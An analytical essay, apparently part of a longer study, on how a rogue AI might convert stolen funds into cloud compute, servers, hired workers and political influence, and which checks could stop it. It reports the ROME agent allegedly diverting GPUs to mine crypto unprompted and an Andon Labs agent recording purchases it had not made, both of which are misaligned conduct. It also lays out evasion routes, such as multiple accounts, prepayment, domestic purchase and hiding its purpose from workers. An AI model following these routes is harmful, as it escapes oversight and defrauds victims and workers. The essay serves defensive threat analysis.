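The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) adds allegations from the American charges that Ho was briefly one of Amazon's largest cloud customers by volume of data, and that Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud.

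In a smaller American case, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million of computing between January and August 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he mined cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million and spent the proceeds on jewelry, travel and a Mercedes-Benz. A judge sentenced him in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the car.

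Reversible payments did little to stop either man. Ho's case involved a credit card, the payment method with the strongest protection, and The Star reports that Merrill got all his money back. But the computing had already run, and the providers were left with the cost. Parks largely avoided paying. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he got the providers to defer his bills. A customer who pays in arrears receives the computing before there is any payment to reverse, so the provider is in effect lending to him. An AI that could get the same terms would not need to steal money first.

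These sums are still small compared with what the larger takeover scenarios would require. Ho's Amazon usage averaged about $57,000 a day over the three months, enough to rent about 670 H100s at the October 2026 price. Parks's averaged about $14,000 a day. Renting 20,000 GPUs would cost about 30 times as much per day as Ho's usage, which was already large enough to stand out among Amazon's customers.

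Mining also wasted most of the computing's value. Ho mined 1,468 units of the cryptocurrency Ether and sold 203 of them for about S$350,000. At that price, all 1,468 would have been worth S$2.5 million, about a third of the S$7.5 million of computing he took. Parks recovered a slightly smaller share. An AI that wanted the computing for its own use would avoid this loss.

These two cases cannot show how often such a fraud succeeds, because prosecutors bring charges over frauds that grew large, and an application that a provider rejected on the first day leaves no court record. Both cases also date from before the shortage, when cloud companies had more machines to spare for new customers.

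### Quotas and customer screening

Cloud companies set quotas on how much computing an account may use, and customers have to request increases. Ho and Parks each had to persuade the providers to raise their limits. For a thief who needs to spend quickly, the quota may matter more than the price. At $3.53 per GPU per hour, a new account with $10 million but a quota of eight GPUs would spend less than $700 a day.

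A request for a higher quota also gives the provider a chance to do *customer screening*, which means checking who is buying, what for and with what money. The providers in these cases did ask questions, but Parks gave one of them a false account of his business and deflected inquiries about odd usage and unpaid balances. Ho used the name of Merrill, a real and wealthy man. He would have passed a check that only confirmed that the customer existed and had a working card, at least until Merrill found out.

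US law requires banks to identify their customers but has not placed an equivalent general duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025.

Such a rule would give investigators better records and might deter people who fear prison. It would do less against an impersonator like Ho, who could present a real person's identity. Parks ran some of his accounts through his own companies, so a provider that verified them would have learned who he was but not that he did not intend to pay. Checks on the source of the money and on what the machines are doing seem more relevant to an AI thief, which has no name of its own to protect and would have to use someone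 else's.

Raising quotas slowly has a similar advantage. If a provider makes every new customer build up a record of paid bills before renting a large cluster, a thief has to pose as an ordinary customer for weeks, which gives the victim of the original theft time to notice. The rule also delays honest startups that suddenly need many GPUs. A provider can risk annoying them when machines are scarce, but when there is spare capacity they would go to a competitor.

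### Computing on someone else's account

A thief can skip the payment stage by using someone else's account. When a customer's software uses an AI company's models, it identifies the customer with a secret code called an API key, and the company charges the usage to that customer's account. Anyone who obtains the key can use the models at the customer's expense.

This happened to METR, the organization behind the estimate of what rogue AI agents could earn from email fraud. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held a METR key. A software flaw silently switched off the login requirement, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. Attackers found the machine and took the key. Over the next three weeks, they used the key to run up about $600,000 in model usage, according to the account METR (2026) published in August.

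METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. First, its staff were used to the heavy usage that testing AI systems requires, and to streams of error messages that usually meant nothing. Second, its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the model provider was refusing for exceeding a rate limit, which might have warned them. Third, the model's developer had donated the credits, so there was no growing bill to question, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key.

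Once the staff realized that the extra usage did not come from their own evaluations, they traced it to the exposed machine, shut the machine down and replaced the credentials. METR believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, more monitoring, and a review of software that researchers put on the public internet.

In terms of the earlier condition, nearly all of the delay here was detection lag, because METR could cut off the key as soon as it knew, without asking a bank or waiting for another company to agree. The case provides little evidence about whether reversal works, since there was no payment that a bank's fraud system could have examined and no stolen money to recall. It is good evidence that an organization can lose about $29,000 of computing a day for three weeks without noticing, even if its staff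 study AI misuse.

A victim who does receive a bill may notice sooner and still lose a lot. Three developers in Mexico said that thieves used their key in February to run up about $82,000 of usage on Google's Gemini models in two days (Maruccia, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*). Their usual bill was $180 a month. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own keys, and the developers said it had offered them no reduction. One of them argued that the provider should halt usage automatically when it jumps so far above normal. In a case like this, an automatic limit would reduce the loss far more than any bank could, because it would act within minutes without waiting for the victim to check the account.

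A stolen model key lets a thief do less than rented machines would. The thief can only query the provider's model, which runs on the provider's computers under the provider's monitoring. An escaped AI could not use the key to install its own weights, though a key to a general cloud account could allow that. The two kinds of theft therefore should not count equally as evidence for a scenario like Sable's.

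### The ROME agent

An AI might also divert computing from the company training it. The best-known claim that this has happened concerns ROME, an AI agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

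The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched the team's records of when the agent was running code. The team concluded that the agent had used GPUs for mining and had opened a connection to an outside computer, although no prompt had asked for either. The paper does not report how much computing the agent used, how many coins it mined or how long the mining lasted.

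The story spread in March 2026. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that neither the researchers nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, said the model had sought money to help it complete its task. Commenters objected that nobody had independently confirmed the incident and that the paper did not explain how the team had established the cause. One pointed out that the passage appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data. The model responsible may therefore have been a different one that was producing training examples for ROME.

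Two other explanations would make the incident much less significant. A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that the connection to an outside computer would be nearly useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to a human intruder. The comments under the first post also quote a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba. According to that statement, a model was investigating unusual processor use during a security audit and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process to examine. If that is right, the model went too far in carrying out an assignment and was not trying to acquire coins.

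The simulation story does not fit well with the paper, which describes real diversion of GPUs and higher costs. Without the logs, an outsider cannot tell which account is correct, so ROME is weak evidence that AI systems seek resources for themselves. It is somewhat better evidence about detection, because the first alarm came from network monitoring rather than from someone reading a bill. Yet the violations kept recurring after that alarm while the team looked for the cause. An early alert shortens the detection lag, but the freeze delay can still be long if the people who receive the alert do not know what to switch off.

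### What survives a cut-off

When a provider suspends an account, the programs on it stop and the customer loses access to whatever is stored there. The provider cannot block access to anything the customer has already copied elsewhere.

A trained model is the most important example. Its weights are a file, and developers normally save copies at intervals during training in case a machine fails. If the account were suspended halfway through training, a thief who had stored those copies elsewhere would lose only the work done since the last one and could continue on other machines.

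The answers a thief gets from someone else's AI model can also be worth keeping. In October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode, a coding tool that stores its users' AI keys, and ran up charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 per user, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode described the breach as a distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. The day after the breach, it told users to revoke their keys. Revoking a key stops further collection, but the attacker keeps any answers already collected.

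Mined coins also remain after the provider shuts down the rented machine, because they are recorded on a blockchain. Ho had mined 1,265 Ether more than he sold. The authorities may still be able to seize such assets later.

The thief does lose the unused credit, any unsaved work and the running programs. Losing the programs matters a great deal to an AI that rented the machines mainly to keep running. Its weights may be stored elsewhere, and its copies may have sent messages or broken into other systems while they ran. But to keep operating, it needs another account with a new quota, another identity that passes screening and another source of payment. An AI that prepared several accounts in advance could move between them with little interruption, so it would be limited much more by how many accounts it could keep open than by how quickly a bank reversed any one payment. Ho, working alone,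 was still mining in March 2018, two months after Amazon had suspended him.

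## Ordering hardware and other physical goods

A cloud provider can suspend a rented machine remotely, but it has no control over a server in the customer's building. An AI that expected to operate for a long time would therefore have reason to buy computers as well as rent them. It might also want laboratory equipment, machine tools or robots, which few companies rent to strangers by the hour. The disadvantage of buying is slow delivery. Few buyers in 2026 could expect a server within the ten days assumed in the earlier $60,000 example.

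### From quotation to power

Suppose an AI steals $8 million and orders 20 eight-GPU servers in a small company's name, at an assumed $400,000 each. A sales team quotes a price, and the seller then checks the buyer, takes the payment and queues the order for manufacture. Later, a carrier delivers the machines, through customs if they cross a border, and technicians install them somewhere with enough electricity. Someone could stop the order at any of these steps.

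| Step | Who could stop the order | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The seller's sales staff | The company has no plausible use for the machines |
| Credit and identity checks | The seller's credit and compliance staff | The company is a shell, or its supposed directors have never heard of it |
| Payment | The banks on either side | The account holder did not authorize the payment, or a fraudster deceived them |
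| Manufacture | The seller | The money came from a theft |
| Shipping | The carrier, or the seller until delivery | The person at the address only forwards goods to someone else |
| Customs | Customs officers | The contents, the real buyer and whether the export needs a license |
| Installation and power | The data center operator or the electricity company | Who owns the machines and how they paid for them |

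The victim's bank learns of the theft but doesn't know that the money is being spent on servers. The seller's staff know about the order but have no reason to doubt money that arrived by wire. If the AI paid the seller straight from the victim's account, a recall request goes to the seller's own bank and links the theft to the order. If the money first went through a mule or a cryptocurrency exchange, the order goes ahead unless an investigator traces the payment.

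Credit checks are a weak barrier to an AI with $8 million in stolen money, because sellers run them to find out whether a customer will pay, and the AI can pay in advance. Offering to do so might make a seller suspicious, though. The US Commerce Department's list of warning signs for exporters includes a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance.

Delivered hardware still has to be powered and installed. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 20 such servers need as much power as roughly 110 American wall sockets can supply, before any cooling. The AI would probably have to rent space in a data center, and the operator could switch off the power even if the AI had bought the machines. A private building would avoid this, but a new grid connection for a large site commonly takes years, partly because large transformers are scarce.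 For a robot arm, someone has to bolt it to the floor, fit it with a gripper and connect it to the other equipment, although an AI could presumably write the control program itself.

### Delivery times in 2026

Companies that used to wait 30 to 45 days for computing equipment were waiting 6, 12 or even 18 months by August, according to an analyst quoted in Network World's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* (2026). He had heard this from firms with 1,000 servers and firms with 10,000. The main cause is that AI data centers are buying memory faster than manufacturers can make it. *卖爆之后，AI服务器盈利与供应链迎来考验* (刘, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that the supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory, would grow by about 16% in 2026 while demand grew by 45%.

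Dell's order book gives a rough check on these waiting times. The company had $95 billion of unfilled AI server orders at the end of July, according to Network World's *Dell's $95B AI backlog shows the infrastructure crunch is far from over*. In the preceding three months, 刘 reports, it booked $16.4 billion of revenue from AI servers. At that rate, the backlog would take about 17 months to clear. The true wait for a new order may be shorter, since Dell expects to ship faster and some customers order well before they want delivery. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reports that one supplier cited waits of up to 30 months for some circuit boards, but a single supplier's worst case is weak evidence of the usual wait.

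These delays can make an otherwise successful theft fail. Suppose the $8 million came from a firm that paid a false supplier, and the firm discovers the fraud after 60 days, when the real supplier asks about its invoice. The bank and the police need another two weeks to trace the payment and reach the server company, so D + F is 74 days. With the old lead time of 45 days, the AI would have had its servers for a month before anyone called the seller. If the lead time is six months, the call comes more than three months before delivery, and the seller can cancel the order and sell the machines to the next customer in line.

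A long wait also exposes the thief to price increases. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* describes manufacturers that, months after signing a contract but before delivery, asked customers for 25% to 45% more. A 45% increase would add $3.6 million to the invented order. The AI would have to find that money, perhaps through a second theft, which would give investigators another payment to trace. A shell company funded by theft would also be unwise to take the manufacturer to court, as an honest buyer can. XTX Finland, part of a London trading group, sued Dell in June 2026 over 1,680 servers that it says it had agreed to buy the previous November.

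The lead times apply only to new orders from manufacturers. A reseller or a failing startup may have machines ready to ship, so a buyer who paid enough might get a few servers within days, although trading firms willing to pay 45% extra would be competing for them. The old lead times would also return once the shortage ended. The chairman of SK Group, which owns one of the largest memory makers, has said the shortage could last until 2030, but other forecasts are shorter.

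### What ships the next day

A shop that has phones, laptops or single graphics cards in stock can send them within a day, so an AI could receive them well before most victims had looked at their bank statements.

It is less clear how much consumer graphics cards would help an escaped AI. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it in memory would take 32 cards, which would draw about 18 kilowatts, as much as a dozen space heaters. The cards would also exchange data far more slowly than the chips in a purpose-built server. A much smaller model could run on one card, so how useful retail hardware is depends a great deal on the size of the AI.

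Criminals have been turning stolen card numbers into retail goods for years. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) gives the best account of how they do it. Its co-authors include an FBI agent and Brian Krebs, the journalist who disputed Florêncio and Herley's conclusions. The researchers worked with the FBI and postal inspectors to obtain records from seven reshipping websites that operated at various times between 2010 and 2015.

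Each site posed as a shipping company and recruited helpers through advertisements for work at home. The operators rented out the helpers to criminals with stolen card numbers. A criminal would buy something like a phone and have the shop send it to a helper. The helper repacked it, attached a prepaid label and posted it to the criminal, usually in another country. These helpers resemble money mules, except that they pass on goods instead of money.

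The largest site handled 5,996 packages in nine months, more than 20 a day. It used 881 helpers to serve 108 criminals, who charged their purchases to 4,208 cardholders. Apple products made up 57% of the goods, and computers and their parts made up 13%. The recorded purchases averaged about $825 per package.

At one site that recorded when helpers joined, a new helper usually received a first package within a few days, and the operators stopped using helpers after about 30 days, just before their first pay was due. One helper asked on the second day when the money would come, then asked again on days 30 and 35. By day 36 the operator had stopped replying. The site promised $2,500 a month, but the researchers found no evidence that any helper had been paid.

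This is fast enough for small goods to arrive before the payment is reversed. Hao and colleagues think it very likely that someone detects a fraudulent card purchase within a month. An express parcel could probably reach the criminal in less than half that time, even with the extra stop. If a chargeback came after that, only the shop would lose money.

But the method works poorly for large sums. Spending $10 million would take more than 16 months at the largest site's estimated revenue of $7.3 million a year. It would also require about 12,100 packages at $825 each, and nearly 1,800 helpers at the site's average of 6.8 packages per helper. The AI would end up with phones and laptops. It could probably write the advertisements and answer the helpers' questions more cheaply than the operators did, but people would still have to handle each package.

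The paper also estimates that reshipping brought in $1.8 billion a year across all sites, a figure that deserves much less confidence than the site records. The researchers used a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch another batch. The fewer marked fish in the second batch, the more fish the lake must hold. If the batches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish and *m* fish appear in both, the estimated total is

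*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Over seven months, one site had 761 cardholder victims, another had 3,569, and three people appeared at both. Extrapolating from that overlap gives about 905,000 victims, or 1.55 million a year. At an average loss of $1,157, that is about $1.8 billion a year. The estimate would have been $0.9 billion if six people had appeared at both sites, and $5.4 billion if only one had. The method also assumes that the two sites drew their victims at random from the same pool. Criminals have good reason to avoid a card that someone else has already used, since the bank may have blocked it. This would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

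The most useful finding for stopping such a scheme is that more than 85% of the labels at each of the three sites with usable label records were for Moscow or its surroundings. The criminals needed a few addresses where they could collect parcels, so Hao and colleagues suggest that postal inspectors look for many unrelated senders posting to the same place. They also suggest checking who buys the prepaid labels. An AI would have the same weakness because it would also need an address and someone there to open the boxes.

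### Checks on the buyer and the product

Reshipping exists partly because many American shops stopped sending goods to countries with a high risk of fraud, which is a crude form of order screening. Sellers of AI chips screen orders more elaborately. The United States requires a license to export the most capable chips to China and some other countries. To comply, a seller checks the buyer's name against government lists of restricted parties. It may also ask for an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the chips, where, and for what purpose. Staff should ask further questions if the order does not fit the buyer's business or the delivery address is a freight company's.

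American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China in spite of these checks. Prosecutors say the accused generally bought through companies that looked like acceptable customers and lied about where the chips would end up. The cases show that a false end-use statement can get a large order through, but not how often this happens, because court records rarely include sellers who turned away a suspicious buyer or smugglers who were never caught.

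The smuggling cases are also an imperfect guide to what an AI could do. The smugglers were people who could sign documents, rent warehouses and meet a salesman. Their customers in China had real money to spend, and nobody was going to report the payments as stolen. An AI spending stolen money would have to deceive the seller about its identity and obtain the goods before the victim's bank could take the money back.

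However, export controls apply to chips leaving the country, so the AI might avoid these checks by buying domestically. If it used an American company to order servers for an American data center, it would need no export license, and the seller might never ask for an end-use statement. The main obstacle would then be ordinary fraud checks, which focus on whether the seller will get paid. None of these checks is designed to detect whether a domestic customer who pays promptly is an AI.

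Synthetic DNA is an exception, because the product itself can trigger an investigation. Many companies that make it compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, so they may stop an order even if the payment is legitimate. A server maker has no equivalent test, because the same machine can run a payroll system or an escaped AI, and nothing in the order shows which it will run.

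### North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea is the closest known case of digital theft paying for physical capability on a large scale. A United Nations panel of experts monitored the sanctions against it until April 2024, when the panel's mandate expired after Russia vetoed an extension. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a replacement outside the UN. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some members of the Security Council appear to feel that the replacement lacks the authority of a body created by the Council. Much of the replacement's evidence comes from unpublished information held by those eleven governments, which outsiders cannot check.

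The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) attributes at least $1.19 billion of stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from Bybit. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

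Stolen coins are not much use to a weapons program until somebody changes them into ordinary money. The hackers mostly rely on brokers in China, who keep a share. The monitoring team believes the hackers had probably cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025, seven months after the theft. Bybit detected and announced the theft on the day it happened, but the theft still succeeded because nobody could freeze most of the coins, so the thieves had months to convert them.

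In a smaller theft in 2024, North Korean programmers working for a cryptocurrency project called Munchables stole coins from it but had trouble moving them elsewhere. The network's own exit route had a 14-day wait, and the faster alternatives accepted only small amounts at a time. The coins went back to the project, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team thinks this was probably partly because the thieves had prepared poorly for laundering them.

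The evidence is thinner for purchases of equipment. The governments say that stolen coins pay for procurement and for the nuclear and missile programs, and this seems likely, since North Korea has little other foreign income on that scale. But the examples in their report do not trace any stolen coins to a delivered product. In one, a North Korean agent intended to spend nearly $1 million in stablecoins on an armored vehicle. In another, a company tried to buy Russian fuel with stablecoins. In the remaining examples, North Korea sold or tried to sell goods, including portable anti-aircraft missiles and several tons of gold. These deals show that some arms dealers will accept stablecoins. It is not known whether any of the purchases went through or used stolen money.

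Even if the governments are right about the procurement, North Korea had a lot of help that an AI might lack. It has had state trading companies and arms dealers for decades. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted 1,000 to 2,000 North Korean IT workers abroad in early 2025, as well as facilitators in places such as Russia, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. At least fifteen Chinese banks handled money for the thefts or the IT workers. North Korea also has between 35,600 and 101,280 manual workers overseas, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. Few of them are likely to be involved in procurement, but they show how large a presence a state can maintain abroad despite sanctions.

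An AI could pay some of the same brokers, who work for a commission and may not care who the client is. Governments can sometimes stop them. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports that Argentina froze some assets in the case of a woman accused of laundering the IT workers' earnings, and that Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. The governments behind the monitoring team also gave China the names and bank details of several brokers, but they say China never indicated that it had acted on the information. Brokers in some countries can evidently stay in business for years.

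North Korea's territory would be harder for an AI to replace. The country has land borders with China and Russia, its own factories and power stations, and police who work for the same state that steals the money. Once a machine tool reaches Pyongyang, no foreign court can have it seized and no landlord can turn off the electricity. An AI renting a room in an ordinary country would have none of this protection unless a government, or an armed group that controlled territory, agreed to take delivery for it.

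## Paying people and buying influence

An AI that had ordered servers would need somebody to unpack them, and it would probably have to pay that person. Unlike almost anything else a thief can buy, work can't be taken back once it is done. Suppose an AI pays a courier $40 of stolen money to carry a hard drive across a city. If a bank reverses the payment the next day, the courier loses his pay, but the drive has still been delivered. Similarly, if an AI buys a political advertisement with stolen money, reversing the payment does not undo any influence the advertisement had on voters who saw it.

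Spending stolen money on people before it can be taken back helps the AI more if it doesn't need the same person again. Someone hired to deliver a package, take a photograph or put up a poster finishes the job before anyone asks about the money. A signed contract is less final because the other party may be able to cancel it. But the AI needs a technician who looks after the servers to keep working after the theft is exposed, and it needs a politician whose vote it wants next year to keep taking its calls.

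### Work before wages

Employees usually work first and get paid later, so an employer with a two-week pay cycle can get up to two weeks of work before paying for it. Suppose an AI steals $200,000 and hires ten people full-time at $25 an hour, or $10,000 a week in total. The day before their first payday, the bank freezes the account and recovers all the money. The AI has already received nearly $20,000 of work, and the ten employees go unpaid. The reshipping sites described earlier did much the same when they dropped their helpers just before the first month's pay was due. An AI willing to cheat its workers might not need stolen money for the first two weeks.

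Freelance sites try to protect workers from this with escrow. The customer deposits the fee in advance, and the site pays it out once the customer approves the work. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, uses this system. Escrow protects workers well from customers who have no money, but less well from those who pay with stolen money, because a bank may reverse the deposit after the worker has finished. Either the worker or the site then bears the loss, depending on whether the site has already paid out.

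However, a large stolen sum is hard to spend quickly on wages. $10 million would pay the same ten people a combined $10,000 a week for 19 years. To spend it in four weeks at the same wage, the AI would need 2,500 full-time workers.

### A shop with an AI manager

AI agents have already hired people. The best-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to run a shop at a profit. Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. To find shop staff, it advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision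 Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna hired two full-time employees.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where another agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the startup. That is a good reason to be careful with the company's claims about how well its agents manage, but the painters and shop assistants did real work.

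The experiment does not show that an AI could have done this alone. Andon Labs obtained the permits and signed the lease, which Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts at $7,500 a month. It also legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, whatever Luna decides. An AI acting in secret would have to find a person or company to fill that role, and a bank would want to know who they were before opening a payroll account.

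### Many applicants and few completed jobs

RentAHuman lets agents hire people without any such company behind them. It opened in February 2026, and by July more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent able to hire people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. This seems right in principle, but there is little evidence that the site has given agents these abilities on any scale.

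*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) is the most careful study of the site. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs visible on February 20, about two weeks after the launch. Together the jobs offered 12,049 places, since one customer may want hundreds of people to do the same thing. Customers had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those recorded no worker. Very few of the places were filled. One table in the paper gives the share as 0.8%, while a count elsewhere in the paper works out at 2.4%.

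It is also unclear how many of the customers were AIs. About a third of the jobs came through the channels meant for software, but people can use those too. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people as well as agents post jobs, and that some of the tasks look designed to add to the hype. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* includes a post from one worker who said he had been paid. But a WIRED reporter who offered himself for $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every task he found was advertising for an AI startup. The site now claims 787,000 profiles but shows no count of completed jobs.

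An AI thief with enough money might fill small jobs on the site quickly, at a median price of $25. The typical listing drew 29 applications, and even on the lower of the paper's two totals, there were at least two applicants for every place. In February, the site lacked customers who followed through and paid.

Spending a large sum that way would be harder, since $10 million would pay for 400,000 jobs at $25 each. Only 14 of the 303 listings required someone to be in a particular place, the kind of job that would matter most to an AI without a body. One asked someone to hand an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time.

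The site's checks seem weak. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. They say the site had no such defenses, and their rules flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. In *Bad Job*, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, of the US Federal Trade Commission staff, describe earlier abuse on sites that sell very small tasks and suggest that smaller platforms may have more of it. But better screening would do little about the jobs an escaped AI would most need done, because a request to collect a box and plug in a server looks innocent.

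### How many workers can an AI manage?

So far, AI agents have been poor supervisors. One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the lab carried out the dismissal (Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna was still too lenient when running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged the delay as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

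The agent in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode (Willison (2026)). Another Andon Labs agent, buying supplies for a conference, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, told Lichtenberg that this agent did well with one task but became overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

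An AI with enough computing power could get around that last problem by giving each worker a separate copy of itself as a manager. An AI that could rob a bank and plan a takeover would presumably also keep track of the rules it sets for workers, such as an attendance policy. Bad supervision seems to be a weakness of 2026 agents, and it would be risky to count on it for long.

Trust could be a harder problem. An employer using stolen money can't sue a worker who takes an advance and disappears, and calling the police would be unwise. Criminals, whom Shulman suggested an AI might hire, are especially likely to know this. They might also insist on cryptocurrency up front, and the AI couldn't reverse the payment if they didn't do the work.

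### When the workers find out

A worker who learns that the wages are stolen may quit or go to the police. With a large staff, it takes only one. If each worker has a probability *p* of reporting the employer in a given month, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one of *n* workers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given worker makes a report in a given month, is 2%. The chance of at least one report in a month is then about 18% with ten workers and 87% with 100. With the 2,500 people needed to spend $10 million in four weeks, a report is practically certain. Real workers don't decide independently, because people in the same building talk to each other. One suspicious worker could warn the others, or a confident one could reassure them.

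But many workers might never find out, in which case *p* is close to zero. RentAHuman labeled the customer as human in 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar examined, including every one that came through the software channels. Workers saw the task but not its purpose. One customer posted seven jobs that asked people to phone an organization and send the answers to a web address, where a program could collect them. A person who made one of those calls would have had nothing to report. When a bank freezes an account, it has no reason to tell everyone who ever received $25 from that account.

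This reply is convincing for errands, which are over before the theft comes to light, but much weaker for a job that lasts. The baristas in Stockholm learned a great deal about their employer by opening its deliveries, and they put its strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". Someone who maintained a room of servers for months would see the address labels, meet the landlord and notice when the police came. A freeze can also end the arrangement without the worker finding out about the theft, because most people stop coming to work when their wages stop.

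An AI that wanted permanent staff would need a steady income, which might come from repeated thefts or, more safely, from an honest business. Reversing payments is more useful against this kind of hiring than against one-off errands, because it can take away the money for future wages, though it can't undo work already done.

### Influence by the click and by the election

Social media followers are the quickest kind of influence to buy, but also the shallowest. Some jobs on RentAHuman offered $1 for following an account, with up to 500 places. Mehta or Deshkumar tried one, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid, but still gained a follower.

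Online advertising can start within hours, and like rented computing it is a metered service. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, $300,000 would buy 30 million views. An AI that charged the campaign to someone else's hijacked advertising account could run it until the owner noticed the bill or the platform became suspicious. Political advertising is slower to start, because the large platforms ask American political advertisers to prove who they are. It is also doubtful that a few days of advertising would achieve much, unless they were the last days before a vote.

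Access to politicians takes far longer to build. The best evidence of what stolen money can buy in politics comes from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers, and prosecutors said he had used their deposits for political donations.

FTX and its staff made an estimated $93 million in political donations, according to lawyers for the bankrupt company (Fortune (2023)). The donations ran from March 2020 to November 2022 (The Block, *FTX debtors want political donations returned by end of the month*). Bankman-Fried gave at least $40 million in two years, most of it to Democrats, and claimed to have given Republicans a similar amount through groups that don't name their donors. Another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, spent about $20 million on Republicans (Fortune (2022)). One in three members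 of Congress had received money from FTX executives.

### What the FTX donations bought

The money had reached campaigns before anyone asked for it back. Bankman-Fried wired at least $27 million in 2022 to Protect Our Future, a political action committee. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that the committee spent up to $2 million on advertisements for Lucy McBath, who was running against another sitting member of Congress, Carolyn Bordeaux. McBath won their primary that May, about six months before FTX failed, so a refund after the failure could not have changed the result.

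It is harder to say whether the money decided the race, because McBath won by about two to one and might well have won anyway. Protect Our Future also spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon, who lost his primary in the same month. His loss shows that a very large sum can fail to win a seat, though two races are too few to establish how much such spending helps.

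Bankman-Fried also wanted favorable rules for his industry. He supported a cryptocurrency bill sponsored by Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Cynthia Lummis, but it never became law. He had donated to Gillibrand, among other politicians, though that doesn't show that the donation influenced her. He also visited the Capitol often, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of his donations from that of his visits.

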